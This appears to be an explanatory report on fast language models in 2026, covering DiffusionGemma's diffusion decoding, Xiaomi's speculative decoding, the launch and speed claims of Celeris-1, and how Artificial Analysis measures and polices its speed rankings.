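The block is finished when the average entropy falls to 0.005 or less and the most probable tokens are the same in two consecutive steps. This takes about 12 steps on average, a quarter of the maximum, and fewer when the text is predictable. Google DeepMind gave the model two tasks with the same simple rule for writing binary digits. A 40-token reply took seven steps when each digit depended on the two digits the model had just written, and four when each digit depended only on digits in the prompt. Extracting data into a fixed format and correcting a short program took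 two or three steps.

### Two stages of training

The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, taught the network to repair damaged text. For each block of 256 tokens, the software drew a noise level t between 0 and 1 and replaced each token with a random one with probability t. Training minimised this loss:

Loss(θ) = −Σᵢ log p_θ(x₀ⁱ | xₜ, zₜ, H)

The symbols mean the same as in LLaDA's loss, except that xₜ is now a block damaged with random tokens. The network also receives zₜ, which is its previous prediction for the block, and H, which here is the cache of the prompt and the earlier blocks.

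LLaDA's loss counts only the masked positions, while DiffusionGemma's counts every position, including the undamaged ones. DiffusionGemma's damaged positions hold random tokens, which look like any other token, so the network has to learn which tokens are damaged as well as what to replace them with.

Gemma 4 couldn't repair text before this stage. It learned to give direct answers fairly quickly but took much longer to learn to reason, and early versions often stuttered or got stuck in loops.

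After the first stage, the model needed many steps to write well. Its scores kept improving as the limit rose to 192 steps per block, which is little more than one token per step. With a limit of 48, it often started well and then fell into a loop. On a genetics question, it correctly worked out how three genes interacted, then repeated the digit 1 and never gave an answer. The loops also made the model look faster than it was. A repeated token is easy to predict, so the entropy fell sharply and the software stopped early.

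The second stage trained the model on its own answers, generated with a high maximum number of steps. A single training objective combined reinforcement learning, which trained the model to earn higher rewards by giving better answers, with sampler distillation, which taught it to reach the same quality in fewer steps.

The two goals reinforced each other. Training made the network more confident in its predictions, so it met the stopping rule sooner. The next round of examples then came from shorter runs, and training on them led the model to use fewer steps. Speed kept improving even after the reward had levelled off.

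On a difficult science test and a programming test, this stage raised the average score by 10 percentage points and increased the number of tokens generated per pass from 5 to nearly 20. It also almost halved the length of the replies. With shorter replies and more tokens per pass, DiffusionGemma finished the tests in less than 5% of the passes that Gemma 4 needed.

The link between certainty and speed also appeared when Google DeepMind fine-tuned the finished model on Sudoku. The share of puzzles it solved rose from zero to 84.4%, and the average number of steps fell from 41 to 11.

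### From tokens per pass to tokens per second

A full block of 256 tokens takes about 12 denoising steps and one pass to store the result, which works out to 256 ÷ 13, or about 19.7 tokens per pass. At roughly 20 tokens per pass, a speed of 1,500 tokens per second requires 75 passes per second, close to the measured rate of about 74.

On the chip itself, each of these passes takes 3.2 times as long as one of Gemma 4's, although it handles 256 tokens instead of one. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* traces most of the extra time to three operations:

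- **Experts.** One token uses eight experts in a layer, but the 256 tokens of a block together use about 84 of the 128. The chip has to fetch all of them from memory, so this part takes 4.3 times as long. In a model without separate experts, the comparable part would take less than twice as long.
- **Choosing tokens.** The software has to calculate a probability for each of 262,000 possible tokens at every position. This takes 3.06 milliseconds, compared with 0.56 for a single token.
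- **Attention.** The calculation that relates tokens to one another takes four times as long.

The speed also depends heavily on the task, even with the same chip and weights. With reasoning switched off, the model wrote 1,981 tokens per second on HumanEval, a test of short programs, but only 732 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. With reasoning switched on, it wrote 951 on Codeforces programming contests. The IFEval replies averaged only 239 tokens, less than one block, so some of the computation went to positions after the end of the reply.

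Measurements from the launch were lower than the 1,500 tokens per second in the August report. vLLM recorded 1,008 on an H100 and 1,288 on the newer H200. In *DiffusionGemma*, Willison (2026) reports receiving 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds from the version NVIDIA hosted, or about 550 tokens per second for the full request, including network delay.

All the laboratory figures are for a chip that serves one request at a time. When Google DeepMind increased the load, DiffusionGemma lost its lead in total output at around 32 simultaneous requests. The team had not yet tuned its software for larger batches, so that threshold could change. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, still warn that diffusion can cost more to run on busy cloud servers, where batching already keeps the arithmetic units occupied.

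### The loss of quality

DiffusionGemma scored lower than Gemma 4 on all 20 tests in the technical report. It can still generate text from left to right, so Google DeepMind tested it that way too. The scores below are with reasoning switched on. They are percentages, except for the Codeforces scores, which are ratings like those used in chess.

| Test | Subject | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 | Loss from Gemma 4 to diffusion |
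|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | Competition maths | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 19.2 |
| Putnam | University competition maths | 67.4 | 74.7 | 81.0 | 13.6 |
| HiddenMath | Maths, unpublished questions | 80.6 | 85.4 | 87.2 | 6.6 |
| MGSM | School maths in several languages | 84.8 | 87.9 | 92.9 | 8.1 |
| GSM8K | School maths | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 | 0.4 |
| BigBench EH | Mixed hard reasoning | 47.6 | 59.1 | 64.8 | 17.2 |
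| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 9.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 77.6 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 5.0 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in several languages | 81.5 | 82.2 | 86.3 | 4.8 |
| MMMU Pro | Questions with images | 54.3 | 63.3 | 73.8 | 19.5 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests | 1,429 | 1,569 | 1,718 | 289 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Harder programming | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 8.0 |
| LBPP | Programming | 81.0 | 86.3 | 89.5 | 8.5 |
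| HumanEval | Short programs | 94.5 | 98.2 | 98.8 | 4.3 |
| BigCodeBench | Programming with libraries | 46.0 | 47.7 | 50.2 | 4.2 |
| Natural2Code | Programming, unpublished questions | 94.0 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 2.3 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 97.4 | 97.2 | 98.7 | 1.3 |
| Tau2 Retail | Customer-service agent | 71.5 | 75.4 | 85.5 | 14.0 |
| Tau2 Airline | Customer-service agent | 69.0 | 72.0 | 76.0 | 7.0 |
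| Tau2 Telecom | Customer-service agent | 28.1 | 33.8 | 43.0 | 14.9 |

Over the 19 tests with percentage scores, Gemma 4 averages 81.6 and DiffusionGemma averages 72.8. DiffusionGemma's average rises to 77.4 when it writes from left to right, one token at a time, so roughly half of the gap comes from writing many tokens at once. Some of the rest probably comes from shorter reasoning, since DiffusionGemma averaged 5,184 tokens per reply when it wrote from left to right, while Gemma 4 averaged 7,207.

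The losses are small on easy tests such as GSM8K and large on tests where every step in a long chain of reasoning has to be right. The MMMU Pro result is partly due to a defect: when the prompt included images, the model sometimes left out the marker that ends its reasoning. It scored higher, at 66.0%, with reasoning switched off.

With reasoning switched off, DiffusionGemma still generally trailed Gemma 4, scoring 50.8% against 80.0% on AIME and 60.6% against 72.6% on LiveCodeBench. These results matter for a comparison with Celeris-1 because it is a non-reasoning model.

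Google DeepMind attributes the gap partly to the short fine-tuning stage and to its decision to favour speed in the second stage. Diffusion itself may not require such a large loss of quality. At high reasoning effort, Mercury 2 scored higher than Gemma 4 on AIME (91.7%) and LiveCodeBench (79.4%), but lower on GPQA Diamond (75.2%). Nobody outside Inception knows how large Mercury 2 is, so its scores can't show how much quality Inception gave up for speed. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag recommend the ordinary Gemma 4 for work that needs the best quality.

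### A trillion-parameter model without diffusion

Speculative decoding avoids this loss because the large model checks every guess. It was much slower than DiffusionGemma in Google DeepMind's comparison, but the drafter in that test guessed only four tokens at a time, and the yield was 1.4 tokens per pass, compared with 3 to 6 for the best methods. At Gemma 4's usual 204 passes per second, a yield of five would allow about 1,000 tokens per second, before subtracting the time for drafting and checking. DiffusionGemma's nearly fivefold lead is therefore specific to the setup tested.

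In the same month, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi showed how much a better setup could speed up an autoregressive model. According to Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026), a version of its trillion-parameter model decoded more than 1,000 tokens per second, and about 1,200 in a demonstration, on one server with eight standard graphics chips. Cerebras had needed its own special chips to run a model of that size at 981 tokens per second.

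Xiaomi and TileRT, a team that develops serving software, combined three changes. They stored the experts, which make up most of the model, at four bits per parameter, so each pass read less data from memory. They kept the rest at its original precision and trained the model to tolerate the rounding. Xiaomi says the model's abilities stayed essentially the same.

They also used a drafter called DFlash, which borrows from diffusion. It fills a block of eight masked positions in a single pass, so a longer draft doesn't need more passes. The large model accepted an average of 6.30 tokens per round for programming, 5.56 for maths and reasoning, and 4.29 for agent tasks. Xiaomi says acceptance in general conversation is "not yet high", so ordinary chat would run more slowly.

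The remaining gain came from the serving software, TileRT. Chen had found that a fast chip wastes some of its time launching many small operations. TileRT keeps one program running continuously on each chip and fetches the next data during the current calculation. At 6.30 tokens per round, reaching 1,000 tokens per second takes about 159 rounds per second, more than twice DiffusionGemma's 74 passes per second. Xiaomi thus reached a similar speed by running more passes that each produced fewer tokens.

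Xiaomi offered this speed only to applicants it approved, from 9 to 23 June, charging three times the usual price for about ten times the usual speed. It also published the compressed weights and the drafter, so other companies can try to reproduce the result.

### Techniques that Celeris-1 may share

Celeris has not confirmed that Celeris-1 uses any of these techniques. Some are likelier than others, given what outsiders can measure.

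Celeris-1 probably writes in blocks and uses a cache. From March to November 2026, Artificial Analysis based its main speed figure on prompts of about 10,000 tokens. With a cache, a model that writes 256 tokens at a time processes 256 positions in each denoising step. Without one, it would process more than 10,000, about 40 times as many, and a speed of 2,158 tokens per second would be very hard to reach. Celeris-1's block size, if it uses blocks, is unknown.

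Celeris probably also used some form of training that reduces the number of steps. Before its second training stage, DiffusionGemma finalised about 5 tokens per pass. At 5 tokens per pass, Celeris-1 would need more than 430 passes per second to reach its August speed. At DiffusionGemma's final number of tokens per pass, it would need about 109 passes per second, which a smaller model or a chip newer than the H100 could plausibly provide. Celeris could have used sampler distillation or another method with the same effect.

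There is less evidence about where the weights came from. Converting a finished autoregressive model is much cheaper than training a diffusion model from scratch, which makes it attractive to a small company, but a speed test can't show which method was used. It also can't show whether Celeris stores its weights at four or eight bits, or whether it combines diffusion with a checking step like the one in speculative decoding.

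## July 2026: Celeris releases Celeris-1 with its own speed tests

Tom Hamer and Jesse Clark founded Celeris after building Marqo, according to Opper's *Celeris*. Marqo makes search software for online shops. The software turns products and queries into lists of numbers, called vectors, and finds the products whose vectors are closest to the query's. Startup Daily's *Blackbird doubles down on ex Amazon duo in $19.4 million Series A* (2024) reports that both founders had worked at Amazon. That year Lightspeed, a venture capital firm that also backs Celeris, led a US$12.5 million investment in Marqo. Marqo planned to move its headquarters from Melbourne to San Francisco.

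Accounts of the release give different dates. The earliest is 22 July, which may be when Celeris first announced the model. Artificial Analysis dates the release itself to 24 July, and Celeris (2026) issued its press release from San Francisco on 27 July. The press release presents Celeris-1 as a model for "real-time AI", meaning uses where a person or program is waiting for the reply.

### The model and its price

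Celeris-1 accepts text and images and outputs text. One request can hold up to 131,072 tokens. Celeris charges $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.70 per million output tokens, so a 1,000-token prompt with a 1,000-token reply costs about a tenth of a cent. At launch, the model was publicly available only in the United States. Celeris hasn't published the weights or said how many parameters the model has.

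The first customers probably paid much more. ModelCompare's *AI Model Intelligence* lists a text-only version with an 8,000-token context, which the reseller NanoGPT offered from 25 July at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Resellers can set their own terms, but Valiopt's *Celeris launches a new LLM focused on speed* gives the same prices for Celeris's own service. By September, Artificial Analysis' *Celeris-1 Benchmarks y análisis de proveedores de API* showed the lower prices. If $2 and $6 were the launch prices, Celeris cut the input price by 90% and the output price by 88% within about two months.

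The price also determines which models Celeris-1 competes with in the speed ranking. Artificial Analysis bases its price ranges on an average that assumes three input tokens for every output token. At $2 for input and $6 for output, the average is $3.00, which falls in the most expensive range, above $1. At $0.20 and $0.70, it is about $0.33, which falls in the range from $0.15 to $1.

Valiopt found that Celeris-1 also launched without native tool calling, a feature that many of its intended users need. The feature is used in agents, which are programs in which a language model works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a customer database. With native tool calling, the service returns each call in a fixed format that the program can carry out directly. Valiopt says Celeris added the feature later. By September, Artificial Analysis listed it as available, together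 with a mode that returns data in JSON, a standard format for exchanging data between programs.

### The company's speed test

Celeris compared seven services, including its own, using ten prompts of about 1,000 tokens each. It collected five replies to each prompt from each service, or 50 per service. Reasoning was off, and replies were capped at 1,024 tokens. The last column below is the product of the two medians, which estimates the length of a typical reply.

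| Model | Median speed | Median time per reply | Implied length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celeris-1 | 1,626 tokens/s | 0.58 s | 943 tokens |
| Mercury 2 | 339 tokens/s | 3.10 s | 1,051 tokens |
| GPT-5 | – | 14.78 s | – |

The implied length for Celeris-1 is plausible because it is slightly below the 1,024-token limit, but the implied length for Mercury 2 is impossible because it is 27 tokens over. The median speed and the median time can come from different replies, which could explain a gap this small. The speed may instead leave out a short wait at the start. At 339 tokens per second, 1,024 tokens take 3.02 seconds, so a wait of 0.08 seconds would explain the gap.

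Celeris-1 generated 4.8 times as many tokens per second as Mercury 2 and completed replies 5.3 times as fast. The second ratio is higher partly because Celeris-1's typical reply seems to have been shorter.

Another account gives Celeris-1's speed as 1,664 tokens per second, about 2% more. Rounding can't explain the difference, because a 943-token reply that took 0.575 to 0.585 seconds has a speed of 1,612 to 1,640. Starting the clock 13 milliseconds later would raise the speed to 1,664, and so would dividing a median length of 965 tokens by the median time instead of taking the median of the 50 speeds. A second run could also easily differ by that much.

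Celeris's claim that its model generates output 24 times faster than GPT-5 fits the company's own data, whether calculated from reply times or from tokens per second. The reply times give a ratio of 25.5. If GPT-5's replies ran to the 1,024-token limit, it generated about 69 tokens per second. Celeris-1's speed is 23.5 times that at 1,626 tokens per second and 24.0 times at 1,664, so the higher figure may be the source of the claim.

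Celeris also reports a median response time of 158 milliseconds, alongside a score of 75.9% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. At 1,626 tokens per second, the model could generate at most 257 tokens in that time, and fewer after allowing for the request to cross the network and the model to read the prompt. The median therefore can't be for the 1,000-token replies in the speed test, which took almost four times as long. It could be for short answers, such as replies to multiple-choice questions, or for the wait before the first token of a longer reply.

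### Weaknesses of the comparison

The test used each service's own count of the tokens it produced. Models divide text into tokens differently, so a service with shorter tokens is credited with a higher speed for writing the same sentence in the same time. A fairer test would run every reply through the same tokeniser, or count characters.

Many replies probably stopped at the 1,024-token limit before the answer was complete. The limit makes reply times easier to compare, because it keeps long answers from making a model look slow, but it also hides a difference that customers would notice. At the same speed, a model that needs 1,500 tokens to answer a question takes longer than one that needs 700, and the limit hides most of that gap.

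Celeris's result for Mercury 2 is much lower than other measurements. Artificial Analysis listed the model at about 987 tokens per second in the same month, nearly three times Celeris's figure. The two tests may have started timing at different points. If Celeris timed the whole request, and Mercury 2 wrote at 987 tokens per second, a 1,024-token reply took about two seconds to begin and 1.04 seconds to write. Google DeepMind's lower estimate, 547 to 600 tokens per second, suggests that the speed also depended on how a customer accessed the model. If Celeris had measured Mercury 2 at 987 tokens per second, Celeris-1 would have been about 1.6 times as fast, instead of 4.8 times.

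Celeris's figure for its own model looks less doubtful, because Artificial Analysis measured a higher speed, 2,158 tokens per second, in August. At that speed, a 943-token reply takes 0.44 seconds to write. Adding the 0.14-second wait for the first token gives the 0.58 seconds that Celeris reported. The two results therefore agree if Celeris timed whole requests and Artificial Analysis timed only the writing.

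GPT-5 was an easy model to beat. OpenAI had released it almost a year earlier, in August 2025, and had built it more for difficult work than for speed. Celeris left OpenAI's much faster programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, out of its test. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI as saying in February that this model was running at over 1,200 tokens per second. Celeris-1 would have been about a third faster than that. According to Willison, the hardware company Taalas had run a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, at 17,000 tokens per second on hardware designed for that one model.

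When Inception launched Mercury 3 in October, it compared the model with newer rivals. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports a speed advantage of four to eight times over GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, both of which it describes as optimised for speed. Mercury 3 ran at 1,068 tokens per second, well below Celeris's figure for Celeris-1, so Celeris could advertise a ratio of 24 largely because of the rival it chose.

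### An outside test with short replies

Valiopt, which helps companies speed up automated customer support, sent the same inputs to Celeris and five other providers. It made three requests to each in every testing interval and averaged the time they took to complete. Celeris-1 averaged 110 milliseconds. The next fastest was OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, which averaged 204 milliseconds on Cerebras's chips.

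Celeris-1 still finished first, but it was less than twice as fast as its closest rival. Valiopt doesn't give the length of the replies, but they must have been short, since at 1,626 tokens per second a model can produce at most 179 tokens in 110 milliseconds. In replies that short, the wait before the first token makes up a large part of the total time. Cerebras is also a stronger competitor than any in the table above.

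Celeris-1 was 94 milliseconds faster than GPT OSS 120B on Cerebras, but at the prices Valiopt quotes, it cost about six times as much for input and eight times as much for output. GPT OSS 120B on Cerebras cost $0.35 per million input tokens and $0.75 per million output tokens. Valiopt therefore advises companies to use Celeris-1 only where speed matters. Celeris-1 now costs less than those Cerebras prices, at $0.20 for input and $0.70 for output, so Valiopt's objection to its price no longer applies.

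### Ten steps of an agent

A customer using a support chatbot waits for one reply at a time, but an agent's user waits for a series of them, because each step depends on the result of the one before. These small delays add up, which is the main argument for using a very fast model in an agent.

If an agent needs ten steps and each requires a reply like those in Celeris's test, Celeris-1 would generate the replies in 5.8 seconds, Mercury 2 in 31 seconds and GPT-5 in 148 seconds. A user might watch the screen for six seconds but would probably turn to something else during a wait of almost two and a half minutes.

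This calculation assumes that the tools respond instantly. In practice the agent also has to wait for a database, a website or a set of software tests. If every step needs the same amount of time, the total is:

total time = number of steps × (model time per step + tool time per step)

Celeris-1's advantage is the ratio of two such totals:

| Tool time per step | Celeris-1 | Mercury 2 | GPT-5 | Gain over Mercury 2 | Gain over GPT-5 |
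|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.8 s | 31.0 s | 147.8 s | 5.3 times | 25.5 times |
| 2 s | 25.8 s | 51.0 s | 167.8 s | 2.0 times | 6.5 times |
| 10 s | 105.8 s | 131.0 s | 247.8 s | 1.2 times | 2.3 times |
| 60 s | 605.8 s | 631.0 s | 747.8 s | 1.04 times | 1.2 times |

In every row, Celeris-1 saves 25 seconds compared with Mercury 2 and 142 compared with GPT-5, but those savings are a smaller share of the total time when the tools take longer. With ten seconds of tool time per step, even a model that replied instantly would need 100 seconds, only 5.8 fewer than Celeris-1. Speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part used to take, a limit known as Amdahl's law.

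The calculation also assumes that every model needs ten steps. A weaker model may choose the wrong tool or misread a result and have to try again. With ten seconds of tool time, each step takes 10.58 seconds with Celeris-1 and 13.10 with Mercury 2, so Celeris-1 can take two extra steps and still finish before Mercury 2, but not three. It could take 23 steps in the time GPT-5 needs for ten.

Many agent steps need much less than 1,000 tokens of output, since a tool call may be little more than a function's name and a few values. Valiopt's results are a better guide to these steps. Ten replies at 110 milliseconds each take 1.1 seconds, compared with 2.0 seconds for GPT OSS 120B on Cerebras. If each tool call takes half a second, the totals are 6.1 and 7.0 seconds, and few users would notice the difference.

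The prompts, however, tend to grow, because an agent usually sends the earlier steps and tool results back to the model each time. In September, Artificial Analysis measured 0.59 seconds to Celeris-1's first token with 10,000-token prompts, as long as an entire reply took in the company's test. Over ten such steps, the waits for the first token would add up to almost six seconds, although a service that reuses its stored results for the repeated part of the prompt could shorten them.

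Celeris-1 therefore suits agents best when their tools are quick and each step needs a reply of several hundred tokens. It also suits voice assistants, because people notice a pause of even half a second in conversation. High writing speed would save the most time on long replies, but Celeris recommends a different model for long texts.

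## August 2026: Celeris-1 takes first place for speed

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis measured Celeris-1 at 2,157.9 output tokens per second, the highest speed among comparable non-reasoning models. Celeris's own July figure was lower, at 1,626 tokens per second, even though the company used prompts a tenth as long. This is probably because Celeris's figure covered whole requests.

The figure is less precise than its decimal suggests, because Artificial Analysis kept replacing old measurements with new ones and the number changed from day to day. In September, a single page on the site listed Celeris-1 at 1,411.9 tokens per second in the summary and 1,301 in a table.

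### The company behind the ranking

Artificial Analysis tests the abilities of language models and measures the speed and price of the services that offer them. It describes itself as independent and says that millions of users and organisations consult its benchmarks. It combines its ability tests into a score called the Intelligence Index but ranks speed separately, so a model can rank first for speed regardless of its score.

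Artificial Analysis sends its own requests instead of relying on providers' figures. It says it sends them from a Google data-centre region in the central United States, using anonymous accounts, accounts with credit, and accounts with access keys that providers have supplied for testing. The location suited Celeris-1, which was available only in the United States at launch, but distance mainly lengthens the wait for the first token, which the August figure leaves out.

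### How the test worked in August

Artificial Analysis had introduced version 2.2 of its speed test on 2 March 2026 and still used it in August. For each endpoint, the procedure for the main speed figure came to this:

1. Every three hours, send a prompt of about 10,000 tokens.
2. Start the clock when the first piece of the reply arrives and stop it at the last.
3. Split the reply into tokens with o200k_base, a tokeniser from OpenAI, and divide the number of tokens by the time on the clock.
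4. Publish the median result of the past 72 hours.

In March, Artificial Analysis raised its default prompt length from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, or about 15 pages, to reflect how businesses use the models. A longer prompt slows generation a little, because the model also has to read the stored results for the prompt on every pass. In Llama 3 8B, these grow from about 0.13 to 1.3 gigabytes, on top of 16 gigabytes of weights, which lowers the model's maximum speed by about 7%. A diffusion model may slow down more, because at every step it has to relate all the positions in a block to the whole prompt, so the longer prompts probably didn't help Celeris-1.

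A long prompt delays a reply mainly because the model has to process it before writing anything. Step 2 excludes this time, which favours services that start slowly and then write fast. On the September page, Celeris-1 took 0.58 seconds to deliver its first token and 0.96 seconds to deliver a full 500-token reply, so 60% of the customer's wait came before the measurement began. The reply arrived at about 520 tokens per second over the full request, compared with a decode speed of 1,301.

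Because the clock starts at the first piece of the reply, the time a diffusion model spends writing its first block may also count as waiting. An autoregressive model can send its first token as soon as it has processed the prompt, but a model that writes in blocks may have nothing final to send until it has finished a whole block. Suppose a model writes and sends a block of 256 tokens every 0.125 seconds. A 1,024-token reply then takes half a second to write, but the clock runs for only 0.375 seconds. Dividing the 768 tokens that arrive after the first block by 0.375 gives the correct speed, 2,048 tokens per second. Including the first block would give 2,731, a third too high. Artificial Analysis defined speed as tokens received after the first piece, which suggests that it leaves the first block out. Whether Celeris-1 delivers its text in blocks is unknown.

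Counting every reply with the same tokeniser fixed a weakness in Celeris's own comparison, which made models with short tokens look faster. If a model's own tokeniser splits a reply into 1,100 tokens and o200k_base splits it into 1,000, a speed of 2,200 tokens per second by the model's own count becomes 2,000. The result measures how fast text arrives, which is what a customer notices. Because the 2,157.9 figure counts o200k_base tokens rather than Celeris-1's own, it can give only an approximate estimate of the model's passes per second.

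Version 2.2 also added prompts with more varied content and a wider range of tasks. Diffusion models generate predictable text, such as code, faster, so Celeris-1 would probably have been measured as faster on programming prompts alone. A customer who mainly needs code might see a higher speed than the ranking suggests.

The median favours a service that is fast in most runs, however slow it is in the rest. One run every three hours gives 24 runs in 72 hours. If a service reached 2,200 tokens per second in 13 of them and 300 in the other 11, its median would be 2,200, although its average would be about 1,330. A daily rush lasting eight hours affects only about a third of the runs, so it could have little effect on the median. However, using a median also prevents one network fault or one unusually fast reply from changing the ranking. Failed requests didn't count as a speed of zero under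 these rules, but they have since November.

### The lead over the next model

If the next-fastest model was Mercury 2, Celeris-1 was about twice as fast, based on the 1,075 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured for Mercury 2 in June. Using Mercury 2's July speeds of 939 and 987 tokens per second, the ratio is 2.3 or 2.2, respectively.

Mercury 2 is a reasoning model, however, and Artificial Analysis compares non-reasoning models only with other non-reasoning models of similar price, although it compares reasoning models with both kinds. Celeris-1 would still have come first with Mercury 2 included, so leaving Mercury 2 out affects only the size of the lead.

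The class also depends on price and includes both open-weight and proprietary models. At the prices listed in September, Celeris-1 is in the middle price range. If Celeris was still charging its apparent launch prices when Artificial Analysis measured the model in August, it was competing with more expensive models instead.

The closest evidence about the runner-up is a ranking of 87 models that MEO Advisors compiled from Artificial Analysis' data on 7 June. Mercury 2 was ahead of gpt-oss-120b (358 tokens per second), Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (317) and gpt-oss-20b (268). Both gpt-oss models are reasoning models, so they probably weren't in Celeris-1's class either. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is a stronger candidate for second place, if Artificial Analysis tested it with reasoning off and its price fell in the right range.

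Celeris-1's lead is easier to estimate than the runner-up is to identify. Apart from Mercury 2, no model at any price on the June list exceeded 358 tokens per second, and Celeris-1 ran at six times that speed in August. Its lead within its own class was therefore probably well above the two to one that a comparison with Mercury 2 suggests, although the list didn't cover every model.

A model released between June and August could have narrowed Celeris-1's lead. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on 21 July, and NVIDIA released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on 11 August. LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which republishes Artificial Analysis' data, listed them at 333 and 266 tokens per second in early December. Those figures use the newer definition of speed, which includes the initial wait, so the models' decode speeds in August could have been higher. Either model would have needed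 about 720 tokens per second to cut Celeris-1's lead to three to one.

There was already a wide gap at the top of the list in June, when Mercury 2 was three times as fast as the second model and the speeds of the models below it were much closer together. Celeris-1 was the first model to overtake Mercury 2 by a wide margin. Both are diffusion models.

### The fastest model and the fastest service

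Artificial Analysis ranks models separately from the services that run them. Several companies may offer the same model at very different speeds, so Artificial Analysis uses one figure for each model. This is normally the speed of the representative endpoint, which is usually the service of the company that made the model. If a model has no representative endpoint, Artificial Analysis uses the median speed across the services it has measured. Only Celeris offers Celeris-1, so the model and the service have the same speed.

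For an open model, the single figure can be far below the fastest speed available. A Cerebras press release from May 2025 gives Artificial Analysis' results for one of Meta's Llama 4 models. SambaNova, a maker of specialised AI chips, ran it at 794 tokens per second, Groq at 549, Amazon at 290, Google at 125 and Microsoft Azure at 54. The median of these five is 290. Cerebras said it regularly exceeded 2,500 tokens per second on open models. Adding a sixth service at that speed would raise the median only to about 420, so the model's rank would be a poor guide to the speed of its fastest service.

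Speeds also differ widely without special chips. vLLM reports that the cloud company DigitalOcean used vLLM's freely available serving software to run the open model DeepSeek V3.2 at 230 tokens per second, more than four times the speed at most other providers.

Services on specialized chips are faster still, and some exceed Celeris-1's August speed. Hart (2026) gives recent speeds for Groq and Cerebras in *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4*. The other figures in the table come from Willison, DigitalToday reporter Hong, and SnipVote's *Qwen 3.8 27B available on Cerebras at 1500 tokens/s* (2026), a machine-written digest of Cerebras's documentation.

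| Service | Model | Tokens per second | Date of report | Compared with Celeris-1 in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas | Llama 3.1 8B | 17,000 | February 2026 | 7.9 times |
| Groq | Gemma 4 31B | up to 3,431 | October 2026 | 1.6 times |
| Cerebras | Llama 3.3 70B | 2,100–2,500 | October 2026 | 1.0 to 1.2 times |
| Cerebras | Qwen 3.8 27B | about 1,500 | September 2026 | 0.7 times |
| Cerebras | Kimi K2.6 | 981 | May 2026 | 0.5 times |

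None of these five models is among the 100 fastest in LLMBase's December list, although the slowest model there runs at only 130 tokens per second. The comparison in the last column is rough because the speeds don't all come from the same test. Some are the companies' own claims, and those marked "up to" are best cases, whereas Celeris-1's figure is a median over three days.

Value The Markets' *Cerebras Systems Unveils Groundbreaking AI Performance Benchmark* credits Cerebras's speeds to a processor made from a whole silicon wafer, custom software for moving data, and speculative decoding. Cerebras offered Kimi K2.6 to enterprise customers, so an ordinary developer couldn't necessarily buy access at that speed.

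A single figure can also understate a proprietary model's best speed. Hart reports that Cerebras provides an "ultrafast" tier for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A ranking that lists only the speed of the model's standard service leaves out that tier.

A faster service may also run an altered copy of the model. Willison notes that Taalas stores the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B at a mixture of three and six bits, which Taalas calls aggressive. Such compression can make the answers worse. To detect this, Artificial Analysis runs a separate accuracy test on selected open models that many companies offer. It can't compare Celeris-1 in this way, because no other company runs it and the original weights aren't public.

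Celeris-1's first place therefore means that no other model in its class had a representative endpoint as fast as its own. Customers who needed speed and could use an open model already had faster options.

### Rules against special treatment

A high place in the ranking is good advertising, so a provider has a reason to treat test requests better than those of ordinary customers. Artificial Analysis forbids this in its integrity terms, which it says put into writing the approach it has followed since it began measuring services. Besides the rule against smaller batches, the terms forbid a provider to:

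- identify test requests, whether by account, internet address, content or timing, and handle them differently;
- send them to separate hardware, a priority queue or a region that ordinary customers can't use;
- answer them with a different model, numerical precision or context length from the one it advertises.

If asked, a provider must also confirm which version of the model it is using to answer the test requests and at what precision. It may use any feature that all customers can get on the same terms, such as stored results for repeated prompts or a faster paid tier.

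To check compliance, Artificial Analysis sends identical requests from its main account and from independent accounts, which it creates and uses as an ordinary developer would. If the results differ materially, it investigates. It can withhold the figures, repeat the test from an ordinary account, remove the provider from its rankings or announce what the provider did. Artificial Analysis has discretion over which services to list, and it still listed Celeris-1 in December.

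This check works well against a provider that favours one account, but less well against one that recognises the prompts, because both accounts send the same text and would get the same fast service. A large and varied set of prompts makes recognition harder. The terms also don't stop a provider from tuning its whole service for prompts of 10,000 tokens, since every customer who sends such a prompt would benefit.

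The terms also cannot correct for a lightly loaded service. They require test batches to resemble those of ordinary traffic, but a service that is a few weeks old may have little traffic. Its batches are then small for everyone, so a fast result accurately measures the speed customers get at that time. That speed may fall once more customers arrive.

DiffusionGemma shows how much this could matter for a diffusion model. It has 3.8 billion active parameters, so at two operations per parameter per token, a pass over one 256-token block takes about 1.9 trillion operations. An H100 at its peak 8-bit rate could do these in about 1 millisecond. The whole pass took 13.56 milliseconds in Google DeepMind's test, so much of the chip's arithmetic capacity was unused. With 32 customers in one batch, the arithmetic alone would take about 31 milliseconds, and each customer's speed would fall by more than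 half. An autoregressive model of the same size processes one position per customer, so its arithmetic for 32 customers would take only about an eighth of a millisecond.

It is not known how many customers Celeris had in August, which chips it used, or how many requests it processed together. At the time, Artificial Analysis tested single and parallel prompts separately, and its main speed figure seems to have come from the single ones. A single prompt adds almost no load, so the result depended on how much Celeris's other customers were using the service. Since November, Artificial Analysis has run every part of the test with several requests at once.

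## August to October 2026: how capable Celeris-1 and its rivals are

Celeris-1 answers short questions about as well as other small, fast models but fails almost every long task that requires using tools. Celeris has published scores on four tests, all made up of short questions. Artificial Analysis has tested the model more broadly, and Opper, which sells access to many companies' models, republishes those results.

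### Short questions and long tasks

The scores below are percentages, except for AA-Briefcase, which uses a rating like those in chess.

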